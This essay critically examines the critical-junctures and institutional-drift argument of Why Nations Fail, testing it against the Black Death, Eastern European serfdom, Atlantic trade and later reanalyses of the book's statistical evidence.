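# Critical junctures and institutional drift in Why Nations Fail

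## The theory: how small differences and large shocks produce divergence

*Why Nations Fail* is a 2012 book about why some countries are rich and others poor. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, wrote it with James Robinson, an economist and political scientist then at Harvard. They had worked together on the question for roughly 15 years, MIT News reported when the book came out. In 2024 they shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with Simon Johnson, their co-author on much of the statistical research behind the book, for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity.

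Acemoglu and Robinson define institutions as the formal and informal rules that govern economic and political life. They think these rules explain the wealth of nations better than geography, culture or leaders' ignorance, and Korea is one of their main examples. North and South were economically and culturally indistinguishable before the country's division after the Second World War. About half a century later, incomes in the South were ten times those in the North.

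Korea got its two sets of rules suddenly, through partition. For most of the world, *Why Nations Fail* describes a slower process by which societies with similar rules ended up with very different ones. In this account, small institutional differences build up by chance, and large shocks then turn them into big ones.

### Inclusive and extractive institutions

Inclusive economic institutions secure property for most people, apply the law impartially, provide basic public services and let people start businesses and choose their work. Extractive ones take income from one part of society for the benefit of another. Property rights alone do not make an economy inclusive. In Barbados in 1680, almost 39,000 of about 60,000 inhabitants were slaves with no rights at all, and the 175 largest sugar planters owned most of them and most of the land. The planters' own property was very safe. A planter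 could sell a slave and expect a court to enforce the sale, since 29 of the island's 40 judges and justices were large planters too.

*Why Nations Fail* counts political institutions as inclusive only if power is spread over a broad range of groups, which it calls pluralism, and the state is centralised enough to enforce the law. Its example of pluralism without centralisation is Somalia, where no clan can dominate the others, but nobody can keep order, protect traders or uphold contracts. The book classes a political system that fails either condition as extractive. This makes "extractive" something of a residual category, which includes Somalia alongside North Korea even though no narrow group controls Somalia.

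Each kind of institution tends to preserve itself. In the vicious circle, a ruling elite writes economic rules that enrich it and uses the wealth to stay in power. This circle can survive even a lost war, as it did in the American South after the Civil War and the abolition of slavery. The sociologist Jonathan Wiener found that in five Alabama counties, 101 of the 236 members of the planter elite of 1850 still belonged to it in 1870, compared with 110 in 1860, before the war. The planters kept their land and used vagrancy laws and voting restrictions to rebuild a cheap, captive workforce.

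The virtuous circle works through coalitions. In 1724 the English authorities tried John Huntridge for helping deer thieves, a hanging offence under a law the governing Whig party had just passed. Robert Walpole, the most powerful politician in the country, personally gathered evidence against Huntridge, but a jury of landowners acquitted him. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that when many groups share power, none can safely let one faction bend the law, because any of the others might be the next victim.

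Economies can grow under extractive institutions. The Soviet Union grew fast from 1928 until the 1970s by forcing labour and capital out of inefficient farming and into industry. *Why Nations Fail* gives two reasons why such growth ends. First, rulers fear creative destruction, the replacement of old firms, skills and technologies by new ones, because it can also remove them from power. When William Lee showed Elizabeth I his stocking-knitting machine in 1589, she refused him a patent, saying that it would make beggars of her subjects; Acemoglu and Robinson think she really feared unrest. Second, control of an extractive state is so lucrative that rivals fight over it. Between AD 180 and the fall of the western empire in 476, Rome had hardly a decade without a civil war or a palace coup.

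### The sequence

If both circles are strong, institutions should hardly ever change course. Critical junctures are the authors' explanation of how they do. Taken together, chapters 4 and 15 of the book give a sequence of five steps:

1. Similar societies drift apart. Ordinary conflicts over income and power end differently in different places, and small differences in the rules appear.
2. A critical juncture arrives: a major event or confluence of factors that disrupts the existing economic or political balance. It changes who has money, whose labour is scarce or who can threaten whom.
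3. The initial institutions, meaning those in force when the juncture arrives, decide which groups can profit from the disruption.
4. The groups that come out ahead rewrite the rules, and one of the two circles then keeps the new rules in place.
5. The societies now differ more than before, and the next juncture works on those larger differences.

*Why Nations Fail* applies this scheme to the Black Death, the opening of Atlantic trade and the Industrial Revolution. Botswana is a smaller case that shows every step. By the nineteenth century the Tswana states of southern Africa had more central authority than most of their neighbours. They also had the *kgotla*, an assembly of adult men that could overrule a chief. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to institutional drift.

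The critical juncture for the Tswana was colonisation. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company was seizing land to the north, and in 1895 three Tswana chiefs sailed to England to ask for protection. They toured the country to win over the public, and Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, agreed that they would stay under the Crown and rule their own people much as before. Why Nations Fail argues that the chiefs succeeded because their institutions gave them unusual authority, and perhaps unusual legitimacy. Britain then mostly neglected the territory, and the Tswana assemblies survived.

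Botswana's independence in 1966 was a second critical juncture. The country had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates, but it also had working limits on its rulers. Colonial rule had destroyed or weakened such limits in much of Africa. The first president, Seretse Khama, had the law changed so that minerals belonged to the nation, and only afterwards announced a big diamond find under his own tribe's land. Over the next 45 years, Botswana became one of the fastest-growing countries in the world.

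The Tswana case fits the theory, except that the gap widened because colonisation changed other societies' rules while doing little to change Tswana ones. Luck also played a large part, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge. While the chiefs were in England, Rhodes was preparing an armed raid on the Transvaal against Chamberlain's objections, which probably made Chamberlain more sympathetic to the chiefs.

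### What "drift" means

The term "drift" comes from biology, where two isolated populations of the same organism slowly grow apart genetically with no pressure pushing them in different directions. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the buildup of random mutations. Biologists define drift a little differently, as the change in how common each gene variant is due to chance in which organisms leave offspring, with mutation supplying the variants. The comparison still holds, because two societies can likewise end up with different rules although neither was moving toward a particular outcome.

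*Why Nations Fail* is less clear about whether the differences add up over time. In chapter 4, Acemoglu and Robinson write that small differences "cumulate, creating a process of institutional drift", but two sentences later that drift "does not even need to be cumulative". In chapter 15 they take the second view, saying that small differences open up, disappear and reappear.

A random walk reconciles most of this, though *Why Nations Fail* does not propose one. Suppose the rules of two societies each change in random steps, independently and of the same typical size. On average, neither society moves ahead of the other in any given direction, but the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps. After four times as many steps, they are about twice as far apart. The gap can close at any moment, so differences accumulate on average across many pairs of societies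 but not necessarily in any one pair.

Why Nations Fail uses Roman Britain as its example of a gap that closed. Under Rome, Britain had coinage, roads, mass-produced pottery and soldiers who wrote letters about grain and hides. Rome gave up the province after AD 411, and by 450 money had gone out of circulation, towns stood empty and people had forgotten how to use mortar. The book concludes that England's later lead did not have deep roots, since the first inclusive institutions emerged in a place where Rome had left almost nothing behind. That seems right, but an empire pulling out its army is hardly slow local drift. The book itself counts the fall of Rome among Europe's critical junctures, so its example of how drift reverses actually shows the effect of a shock.

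They also use "drift" in a way that fits the analogy poorly. They write that European institutions drifted "in a similar fashion" because the countries of Europe went through the same junctures. Random drift would not carry separate populations in a common direction, so the similarity must come from the shared shocks. In the book, "drift" sometimes means undirected divergence, as step 1 requires, and sometimes just gradual change.

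### Contingency and the Spanish Armada

Chance also matters at the juncture itself. Acemoglu and Robinson insist that initial institutions do not determine the outcome. Coalitions may or may not form, leaders may or may not be competent, and a revolution may simply install a new tyrant.

The main illustration in *Why Nations Fail* is the Armada, the fleet that Philip II of Spain sent against England in 1588. Spain had the stronger navy, while England relied on privateers and independent merchant ships. Many people expected Spain to win, tighten its monopoly of the Atlantic and probably depose Elizabeth I. But the experienced Spanish commander had died, his last-minute replacement, the Duke of Medina Sidonia, made strategic mistakes, and the weather was bad. The English destroyed much of the fleet, which opened the Atlantic to them on more equal terms. Without that victory, the book argues,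 the events that led to England's pluralistic institutions after 1688 "would never have got moving".

The book does little to support this strong claim. It does not work through what a Spanish landing would have led to, or discuss whether English merchants might have got into Atlantic trade some other way a generation later. The example is also in tension with the rest of the theory. If a storm and a bad admiral could decide whether England had an Atlantic juncture at all, then England's small institutional differences mattered only because the Spanish invasion happened to fail. The two ideas fit together best if the theory is read as a claim about odds, in which institutions make some outcomes more likely and events determine which one occurs. The book comes close to saying this when it describes opponents of absolutism as "far more likely" to prevail in England than in France or Spain.

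### How political scientists use the same words

Political scientists were studying critical junctures long before 2012, and their usual definitions differ from the book's, which requires only a disruptive event. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a juncture by the choices open to people, as a relatively short period in which their decisions are much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. Under this definition, a disaster that left everyone with the same options as before would not be a critical juncture, even if it killed many people.

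Two consequences of their definition matter for *Why Nations Fail*. A juncture need not produce change, because people may have a wide choice and still restore the old order. It must also be short compared with what follows, so a decade can count as a juncture for an outcome a century later. They call a cause that builds up slowly until it passes a threshold a tipping point, not a critical juncture. By that standard, Atlantic trade is a doubtful critical juncture because it enriched English merchants over several generations.

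Capoccia and Kelemen also complain that large-scale historical studies tend to explain divergence by the conditions before a juncture and neglect the decisions made during it. They were writing about earlier work, but the same complaint could be made about step 3 of the sequence. Other scholars see nothing wrong with the practice, and Collier and Munck (2022) describe this division in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*. Some scholars, including Capoccia and Kelemen, make free choice part of the definition of a critical juncture. Others hold that earlier conditions often shape junctures strongly and that the amount of contingency is something to find out case by case. Collier and Munck place Dan Slater and Erica Simmons in this second group, whose *Informative Regress* (2010) studies the prior conditions that combine with a juncture to send countries down different paths.

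Although Acemoglu and Robinson often refer to luck, their view is closer to that of Slater and Simmons. Robinson has since joined the political scientists' discussion with a chapter on colonialism and long-term prosperity in the volume Collier and Munck edited.

"Drift" is the more confusing term, because in political science it means nearly the opposite of what it means in *Why Nations Fail*, where the rules themselves change. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use it for rules that stay the same but have different effects as circumstances change. The standard example is a minimum wage that does not rise with inflation and so loses value every year. Jacob Hacker developed this usage in work published in 2004 and in a 2005 volume edited by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen. Galvin and Hacker are most interested in cases where the people who gain from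 an outdated rule deliberately block its repair, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson's drift has no direction and nobody steers it. Because of these differences, evidence for one kind of drift is not evidence for the other.

### Could anything refute it?

An obvious worry is that the theory could fit any outcome after the fact. People usually recognise a critical juncture by its large consequences, and they pick out the small difference that mattered once they know who came out ahead. Drift can explain a gap that widens or one that closes, and contingency can explain why the better-placed side lost.

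The book gives some grounds for the worry that the decisive small differences can be identified only in hindsight. Acemoglu and Robinson write that few people in 1588 could have understood that a critical juncture was on its way. At that time, the representative assemblies of England and Spain both had power over taxation. If Spain had become the constitutional monarchy, a historian could have cited its assembly's power over taxation as the small difference that explained the outcome.

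In chapter 15, Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a theory in which small differences and contingency play key roles will have limited predictive power, but they deny that this is a shortcoming. They write that small differences and contingency are "part of the shape of history". Nobody in the fifteenth century could have foreseen that Britain would make the breakthrough, and a theory that made it look inevitable would be wrong.

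This is a fair answer to the complaint that the theory forecasts badly, but not to the complaint that nothing could count against the theory. Seismologists cannot say when the next earthquake will come, but evidence that earthquakes had nothing to do with faults would count against their theory. Similarly, it would count against this theory if the same shock had, on average, the same effect regardless of the institutions already in place. Testing that requires many cases, measurements of institutions from before each shock, and a list of shocks drawn up without looking at what followed them.

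Capoccia and Kelemen warn that leaving out "near misses", the junctures after which the old order came back, biases the comparison. Acemoglu and Robinson only partly avoid this problem. They do include disappointments, such as the end of colonial rule, which they treat as a juncture that reproduced extractive government under new rulers in most of sub-Saharan Africa. But they do not look for the cases that would count most against their theory, in which large shocks struck somewhat different societies and left them no further apart than before.

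*Why Nations Fail* makes some forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. It lists Burundi, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Brazil and Mexico among the countries likely to grow over the next several decades, and calls sustained growth in Colombia very unlikely. Rwanda has grown fast, but Burundi remains one of the poorest countries in the world, and Colombia's economy has grown faster since 2012 than Brazil's or Mexico's. This record is not impressive so far, though a dozen years is a short time to test a theory about centuries.

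The best-known forecast in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) was that China's growth would continue "for a while" and then run out of steam, particularly once the country reached a middle-income standard of living, unless its political institutions became inclusive first. The book argued that this growth came from adopting existing technology and investing heavily, under a party that would not tolerate creative destruction. One example was Dai Guofang, a private entrepreneur who began building a giant steelworks in 2003 in competition with state firms and was under arrest by the following spring.

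China's politics have since moved the other way. In 2018 the country abolished term limits for its president, and in 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a large private finance company, days before it was due. Growth has slowed from about 10 per cent a year in the three decades before the book to about 8 per cent in 2012 and about 5 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. Some outside economists think these official figures are too high. A long property slump has also strained the economy.

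China's growth has slowed, as *Why Nations Fail* predicted. But economies that are catching up nearly always slow as they get richer, and Japan and South Korea did so under pluralistic governments, so a slowdown alone is weak evidence about institutions. The World Bank already classed China as an upper-middle-income country when the book appeared, and income per head in dollars roughly doubled between 2012 and 2024. China's technological progress is harder to reconcile with the theory. Chinese firms now lead the world in making electric cars, batteries and solar panels, and they have displaced established producers at home and abroad. This looks much like creative destruction under extractive political institutions, which should not last according to the theory. Since the forecast had no date, its defenders can still argue that this will end.

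A clear verdict on China would bear on whether lasting growth needs inclusive politics, but not on whether drift and critical junctures explain how countries came to have different institutions. Evidence on that second question has to come from the past.

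## The Black Death: comparing Western and Eastern Europe

Acemoglu and Robinson introduce critical junctures in *Why Nations Fail* with the Black Death, which reached the Black Sea port of Tana in 1346 and England in 1348. It is their clearest example of one shock with opposite results, because in their account it helped to free the peasants of Western Europe and to enserf those of the East.

### The book's account

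According to the book, the plague killed about half of England's population. Until then, lords had held their land from the king, and serfs had worked it. A serf owed his lord unpaid labour, fines and taxes, and could not move away without permission from the lord, who was also his judge.

The plague killed so many people that the survivors could bargain. In 1349 barely two tenants remained on a manor belonging to Eynsham Abbey, and they told the abbot, Nicholas of Upton, that they would leave unless he made a new agreement. He reduced their fines and unpaid labour. The government responded to this bargaining with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. Workers who left before the end of their term faced prison. The statute also forbade employers to pay more than the old rates, because lords were luring away one another's peasants.

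In 1381 the rebels of the Peasants' Revolt, led by Wat Tyler, captured most of London. They eventually lost and Tyler died, but according to Acemoglu and Robinson nobody tried to enforce the Statute of Labourers again. Labour services dwindled and wages rose.

This account makes the break look sharper than it was. In 1388 Parliament passed another statute that capped wages and barred labourers from leaving their district without a permit. Serfdom also declined slowly, from about two million people in 1300, roughly half the English population, to about one million in 1400 and only a few thousand in 1500. The historian Mark Bailey studied 28 manors and traced the decline back to the 1350s, a generation before the revolt. He found that the main cause was peasants moving away, rather than rebellion or lords formally freeing them.

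*Why Nations Fail* says that Eastern European landlords took over large tracts of land after the plague, expanding estates that were already bigger than those in the West. Eastern towns were smaller and weaker, and peasants were less organised. The effects of these differences became especially clear after 1500, when Western Europe began to buy Eastern grain and livestock. The valleys of the Elbe, Vistula and Oder supplied 80 per cent of Amsterdam's rye imports. Landlords met the demand by making peasants do more unpaid work, and historians call the result the Second Serfdom.

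At Korczyn in Poland, the lord paid for all the work done for him in 1533, but by 1600 nearly half of it was unpaid. In Mecklenburg, in northern Germany, workers owed a few days of unpaid labour a year in 1500, one day a week in 1550 and three days a week in 1600. In 1514, just after putting down a great peasant rising, Hungarian landlords took complete control of the land and imposed one day of unpaid labour a week. This rose to two days in 1550 and three by the end of the century. English peasants had lost their revolt too, so defeat does not explain why the two countries diverged.

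Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the divergence between Western and Eastern Europe after the Black Death to small initial differences in institutions. They write that in 1346 Eastern lords were only a little better organised than Western ones and had slightly more rights.

### Why scarce labour can mean more force or less

The best-known reason to expect more force comes from Evsey Domar's conference paper *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), which he published as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). Where good land is plentiful and free, a peasant can earn as much on his own farm as anyone could afford to pay him. A landowner who hired him at that wage would have nothing left over, so landowners can live off their estates only if somebody stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all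 three at once.

His main case was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state had been handing out estates to support a growing army, while peasants were leaving the central regions for newly conquered land along the Volga. The new landowners had nobody to work their land, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

Domar did not think this was enough to predict the effect of a plague. A fall in population makes each peasant's labour more valuable, which helps peasants as long as they stay free but gives lords more reason to end their freedom. He admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" for England after 1348. He guessed that English landowners never united behind serfdom because the plague had hit their estates unequally, and those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

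The historian Robert Brenner, whom Acemoglu and Robinson credit as a major influence, thought that economic forces could not determine whether serfdom survived. In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), he disputed Michael Postan's supply-and-demand explanation for the end of serfdom, in which lords had to compete for the few remaining tenants and so gave up their controls over them. Brenner replied that population had risen and fallen in similar ways across Europe, with very different results for the peasants. In his view, the outcome depended on the relative power of lords and peasants, which population changes do not usually alter.

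Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) put both economic forces into one model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. An employer chooses how much to spend on means of coercion, which they call "guns", and offers the worker a contract that pays a wage if the work succeeds. A worker who refuses gets the value of his best alternative, *ū*, minus the harm the employer can do him, *g*. The larger *g* is, the worse the contract he will accept. Guns are most useful to an employer who wants hard work, because hard work succeeds more often, and the threat of force can reduce the wage paid for each success.

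In this model, scarce labour has two opposing effects on coercion. Fewer workers produce less, so the price of output rises, which makes effort more valuable and coercion more profitable. But towns and other employers compete harder for the remaining workers. An employer whose workers have good alternatives settles for less effort, and so spends less on coercion. Coercion therefore increases only if scarcity raises the price of output by more than it raises the value of workers' alternatives.

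In the model, a peasant who runs away may end up with another coercive lord, so harsh treatment on neighbouring estates worsens every peasant's alternatives and encourages each lord to use more force. This feedback is one way a modest difference between regions could grow.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the same shock could lead to different outcomes in two similar regions. Suppose a lord who uses force pays his workers only enough to live on, so his gain per worker is the free wage minus subsistence. The plague raises that gain from 2 to 6 in both regions. It also raises the cost of holding on to workers, who now have better places to run to.

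| | Gain from force | Cost in the West | Profit in the West | Cost in the East | Profit in the East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After the plague | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Using force is profitable in both regions before the plague. Afterwards it is profitable only in the East, where it is four times as profitable as before. But the example assumes that costs rose much more in the West, and historians have to document that.

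The small initial difference, 1.8 against 1.5, explains little of the divergence here. If costs had risen by the same factor in both regions, the regions would have diverged only if that factor was between about 3.3 and 4. A smaller increase would have left force worthwhile in both, and a larger one in neither. A small difference can decide the outcome by itself only if the shock is about the right size.

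Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that costs and gains might have moved differently in East and West because Eastern workers had few towns to escape to and Western demand kept the price of Eastern grain high. They call this explanation plausible but do not test it against data.

### Did the same share die everywhere?

The book's comparison also requires that East and West suffered the same shock. Acemoglu and Robinson write that "everywhere a similar fraction of the population perished", and Brenner's argument relies on a similar assumption. This assumption is hard to check from documents. Historians have worked out death rates for parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and have often applied those rates to places with hardly any records, such as Hungary and Bohemia.

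In *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) used pollen from lakes and wetlands instead. Medieval grain farming needed a lot of labour, so if half the people in a region died, cereal pollen should fall and pollen from the shrubs and trees that take over abandoned fields should rise. The team gathered 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries, grouped the sites into 21 regions and compared the century before the plague with the century after it. They recalculated the differences on 10,000 random resamples of the data to see which were larger than chance would produce. They also checked the method in Sweden and Poland, where the pollen followed the same trends as payments of a tax to the pope.

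Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. It held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, as well as in Ireland and parts of Iberia. The Polish result agrees with what historians already knew from documents about the fourteenth century, when Poland had new settlement, growing towns and few wars in the central provinces.

Pollen measures farming rather than deaths, and incoming settlers could have kept fields in use after heavy losses. The samples are on average 58 years apart, so they cannot clearly distinguish the Black Death from the plagues that followed it, although comparisons over shorter periods gave nearly the same results. Izdebski and colleagues also lacked enough sites in central and northern England and in the Low Countries, and so could not test much of the Western side of the book's comparison. Even so,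 if half of Poland's people had died, its grain farming should have shrunk, and it did not, so the book's claim about equal death rates is probably wrong.

A milder plague in the East would have given peasants there less new bargaining power. Some of the divergence between East and West may then come from the size of the shock rather than from differences in institutions. A milder plague would also weaken the argument that the plague pushed Eastern lords to use force by making labour scarce.

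### Plague or grain?

The timing raises another problem. By the book's own figures, peasants in Mecklenburg still owed only a few days of unpaid labour a year in 1500, about 150 years after the plague. Domar cites a Polish constitution of 1493 that let a peasant leave once he had settled accounts with his landlord, though he also mentions a historian who dated Polish serfdom to the fourteenth century. The heaviest burdens came with the grain trade, long after the plague. In the terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, buyers in Amsterdam raised the price of output.

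A defender of the book could answer that the plague began the process by leading Eastern lords to enlarge their estates and start restricting peasants' freedoms, and that Western demand for grain then widened the existing gap between East and West. This would fit the theory, in which each juncture acts on the differences left by the last. But it would make the Second Serfdom the product of two shocks, and the plague's share could be small. To measure that share, historians would need to know how labour services changed between 1350 and 1500, before the grain trade expanded, but the book's figures start in 1500.

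It is also unclear how different the East was to begin with. Brenner called Germany west and east of the Elbe "probably the pivotal comparative case" and argued that the eastern peasants were less able to organise against their lords. The historian Heide Wunder challenged his account in *Peasant Organization and Class Conflict in Eastern and Western Germany*. Lords had attracted settlers to many eastern villages in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries by offering them good terms, so the "second" serfdom was the first that these settlers' descendants experienced. On paper, many of these peasants were freer in 1346 than English serfs.

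### Comparisons within smaller areas

If labour was scarce in both Western and Eastern Europe after the Black Death, but peasants became free only in the West, then scarcity does not always free peasants. But the comparison cannot show which difference between the regions mattered, because they differed in their lords, towns, access to grain markets and probably death rates.

Peters, in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, adds one more difference. She argues that serfdom was against the interests of rulers but that most nobles needed it to keep their position. Using data from the fourteenth to eighteenth centuries, she finds that serfdom came to areas where the ruler had few other ways to pay for war and so depended on the nobility. This is also an institutional explanation, but it concerns royal finances more than how peasants were organised.

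Studies within one area can hold more of these factors constant. The German-speaking lands are well suited to such studies because the plague was severe in much of the west and mild in much of the east, and because hundreds of small states allowed local traditions to survive. Political scientists have scored German districts by the death rates recorded in surrounding towns, giving nearby towns the most weight, and compared the scores with much later outcomes. They adjusted for how urban each area was in 1300, its elevation, and its distance from the sea, ports, rivers and trading cities.

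In the 1871 election, districts with plague exposure one standard deviation higher gave the Conservative Party, which defended the landed nobility, a vote share 11 to 14 percentage points lower. Land was also more equally divided in these districts, with a Gini coefficient 0.04 to 0.06 lower (0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality). In July 1932, the Nazi vote share was 3 to 9 points lower for the same difference in exposure. Among 325 towns, those more exposed to the plague were more likely to introduce elections for mayors, councils or other local offices between 1300 and 1500, although this result is weaker in some versions of the analysis that adjust for other factors.

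The proposed explanation is that lords could keep wages down only if they agreed not to poach one another's workers. The agreement held after light losses, but after heavy losses the temptation to poach was too strong. This is a problem for *Why Nations Fail* because it makes the size of the shock decisive, whereas the book argues that the same shock had different effects because institutions differed. However, the mildly affected areas were mostly in the east, so anything else that set eastern Germany apart could produce the same pattern. The main results hold after adjusting for Prussian rule and old political borders, which reduces this concern, but other events over five centuries could still have contributed to the pattern.

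Dittmar and Bosshart's *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* comes closer to the book's view. They find that eastern and western German cities had developed similarly before the plague, although the west was more politically fragmented. After the plague, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the western cities. Local self-government advanced in the west but not in the east. Dittmar and Bosshart attribute the divergence to regional political differences. Unequal death rates could still explain part of the divergence, because survivors in hard-hit areas earned more and could buy more of what towns made.

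In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's idea on 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757, all under serfdom. On balance, villages with more land per worker had more coercion. The effect was much stronger when they also counted animal labour, and it weakened as land became more abundant. They conclude that economic conditions help shape serfdom, even though politics matters too.

In Bohemia, lords used more force when labour was scarce, while in England serfdom declined when labour was scarce. This is consistent with the idea that the effect of scarcity depends on how much power lords already have. But the Bohemian villages all belonged to a society where lords had already won, so comparing them cannot show why lords won there and lost in England.

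## Atlantic trade and colonial settlement: the statistical tests

Besides comparing East and West after the Black Death, we can test the theory on many countries at once. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) tried this in *The Rise of Europe* for the opening of Atlantic trade. Their definition of Atlantic trade covers trade with the Americas and Africa, and with Asia by the Atlantic route, including colonies and slavery.

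### Merchants and the Crown

In their explanation, the political effect of the trade depended on who received the profits. The profits strengthened the Crown where it controlled overseas trade. Where it could not monopolise that trade, they went to merchants outside the royal circle, who wanted protection from arbitrary taxes and royal monopolies and could now afford to fight for it.

The English Parliament blocked many attempts by Tudor and Stuart monarchs to create monopolies, and individuals and small partnerships carried on most of the country's trade. In Portugal the state ran the Asian spice trade, using the navy as a merchant fleet, and all spices had to pass through the Casa da Índia in Lisbon. The Crown of Castile held a monopoly on Spain's colonial trade and managed it through a House of Trade in Seville. France was an intermediate case. Its Protestant merchants grew rich early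 on, but the monarchy defeated them and then kept much of the overseas trade for itself.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that English profits from Atlantic trade averaged about £40,000 a year in 1576–1600, £200,000 in 1601–1650 and £500,000 in 1651–1675, all in 1600 prices. Royal revenue was about £500,000 in 1600 and £850,000 in 1640, so in the decades before the Civil War of the 1640s the merchants' profits equalled roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the king's revenue. Armies were small enough for such sums to matter. Parliament won the battle of Naseby with 13,000 men, and a soldier cost about £27 a year. The Earl of Warwick made at least £50,000 from privateering in one year, enough to pay nearly 2,000 soldiers for a year, and he used his fortune against the king. James I had seen the danger earlier. When the Virginia Company was electing its treasurer, he told it to "choose the devil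 if you will, but not Sir Edwin Sandys", a leader of the parliamentary opposition.

The profit figures are rough. The estimate for 1601–1650 starts with the profits of the Dutch East India Company between 1630 and 1670 and halves them because English trade with Asia was about half as large. This gives £100,000 a year, and the same amount is assumed for the Americas. Much of the Asian half also passed through the English East India Company, which held a royal monopoly and sided with James II in 1688. But in the Civil War, even many merchants with royal monopolies supported Parliament. Merchants' dependence on the Crown for their trade therefore did not reliably predict which side they took.

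Oceanic trade can hardly have started the Dutch revolt against Spanish rule, though it may well have helped the Dutch finish the war. Merchants led the revolt from 1572, and the province of Holland raised its yearly contribution to the war from 960,000 guilders in 1579 to five million in 1599, all before the Dutch East India Company was founded in 1602. To show that oceanic profits overtook those of the older Baltic grain trade, Acemoglu and colleagues use company profits from even later, after 1630, and compare them with Baltic profits in the 1590s.

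### The 2005 test

The data cover 24 European countries at eight dates from 1300 to 1850. Reliable income figures did not exist for most of them, so Acemoglu and colleagues used urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000, as a stand-in. They measured institutions by constraint on the executive, a score from 1 to 7 for how far a ruler's power is limited. They took the scores for 1800 and 1850 from an existing political science dataset and assigned the earlier ones themselves, mainly from a one-volume encyclopedia of world history.

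The countries classed as Atlantic traders are Britain, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal. Their urbanisation rose from 10.1 per cent in 1500 to 24.5 per cent in 1850, while in the rest of Western Europe it rose from 11.4 to 17 per cent. The traders had shown no such lead before 1500. Atlantic ports also outgrew other cities, whereas Mediterranean ports grew at about the same rate as inland towns. Perhaps countries that were going to prosper anyway were the ones that took up ocean trade. "The Rise of Europe" checks this by replacing the list of traders with a geographic measure, the ratio of a country's Atlantic coastline to its area, and gets similar results.

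This shows that growth was concentrated on the Atlantic, but direct profits from trade and slavery could explain that without any change in institutions. The authors doubt that the profits were large enough, because commodity trade with other continents was less than 4 per cent of Western Europe's output before 1800.

Their test of the role of institutions is a three-way interaction effect. It asks whether growing Atlantic trade went with faster urban growth, whether it did so specifically in the trading countries, and whether the gain was larger where rulers had been more constrained at the start. The starting score is the average for 1400 and 1500. The estimated coefficient is 0.021, and the volume of trade, measured as a natural logarithm, rose by 3.74 between 1500 and 1800, which means that it grew about 42-fold. For a trading country that started at 3 instead of 1, the extra urban growth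 is

0.021 × 2 × 3.74 = 0.157, or 15.7 percentage points.

For a country starting at 1, the estimated effect of the trade was slightly negative.

The trading countries all started above 1, with averages of 3 for the Netherlands, 2.5 for England, 2 for France and 1.5 for Spain and Portugal. The same formula puts the Netherlands about 12 points ahead of Spain, and England about 8 points ahead.

These five averages also provide nearly all the evidence for the interaction, because the other 19 countries were not Atlantic traders. Anything else that put the Netherlands and England ahead of France, and France ahead of Spain and Portugal, could produce a similar result. Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for religion, wars, Roman heritage and latitude when they estimated the overall effect of trade, but not in the interaction results they published. Excluding Britain also roughly halves the estimated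 overall effect of being an Atlantic trader on urbanisation by 1850, from 8.5 percentage points to 4.3.

### Was Spain more absolutist than England?

The test depends on Spain and Portugal having had weaker limits on their rulers by 1500. In *Comparative European institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385-1800*, Henriques and Palma (2021) compared England with Portugal and with Castile, which made up about three-quarters of Spain. They found no evidence of weaker limits in records of parliaments, taxes, coinage and debt from before the English Civil War.

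| Years in which parliament met | England | Castile | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1549 | 20 | 22 | 4 |
| 1550–1599 | 21 | 35 | 4 |
| 1600–1649 | 24 | 38 | 5 |
| 1650–1699 | 29 | 11 | 7 |
| 1700–1749 | 48 | 5 | 0 |

Frequent meetings may only mean that a king often needed money, so the study also counted how often parliaments resisted. Between 1385 and 1600 the English Parliament refused no royal requests for a tax, while Castile's refused 2.4 per cent and Portugal's 7.3 per cent. Up to 1700, English parliaments are known to have cut the sum requested for 4 of the 139 taxes they approved, compared with 13 of 91 in Castile. Tudor governments also reduced the silver in the penny by 83 per cent between 1542 and 1555, while Spanish and Portuguese coins were stable. Lenders seem to have trusted the Castilian Crown, which paid 7.14 per cent on long-term loans in 1500–1519, when private borrowers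 paid about 10 per cent. Around 1650 the English government paid 11.2 per cent, twice the private rate.

Some of these measures are ambiguous, because a king who expects a refusal may ask for less or avoid calling parliament. Henriques and Palma suspect this is why Portugal's parliament met so rarely. But the measures mostly agree, and so do newer estimates of income per head, in which sustained English growth starts only after 1650.

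Henriques and Palma then gave England, Spain and Portugal new constraint scores and reran the 2005 test. The interaction lost statistical significance in nine of twelve versions. It stayed significant in the version used in the worked example, but the coefficient fell from 0.021 to 0.007.

| Average score for 1400 and 1500 | Acemoglu and colleagues | Henriques and Palma |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 (unchanged) |
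| England | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| France | 2 | 2 (unchanged) |
| Spain | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Portugal | 1.5 | 4.5 |

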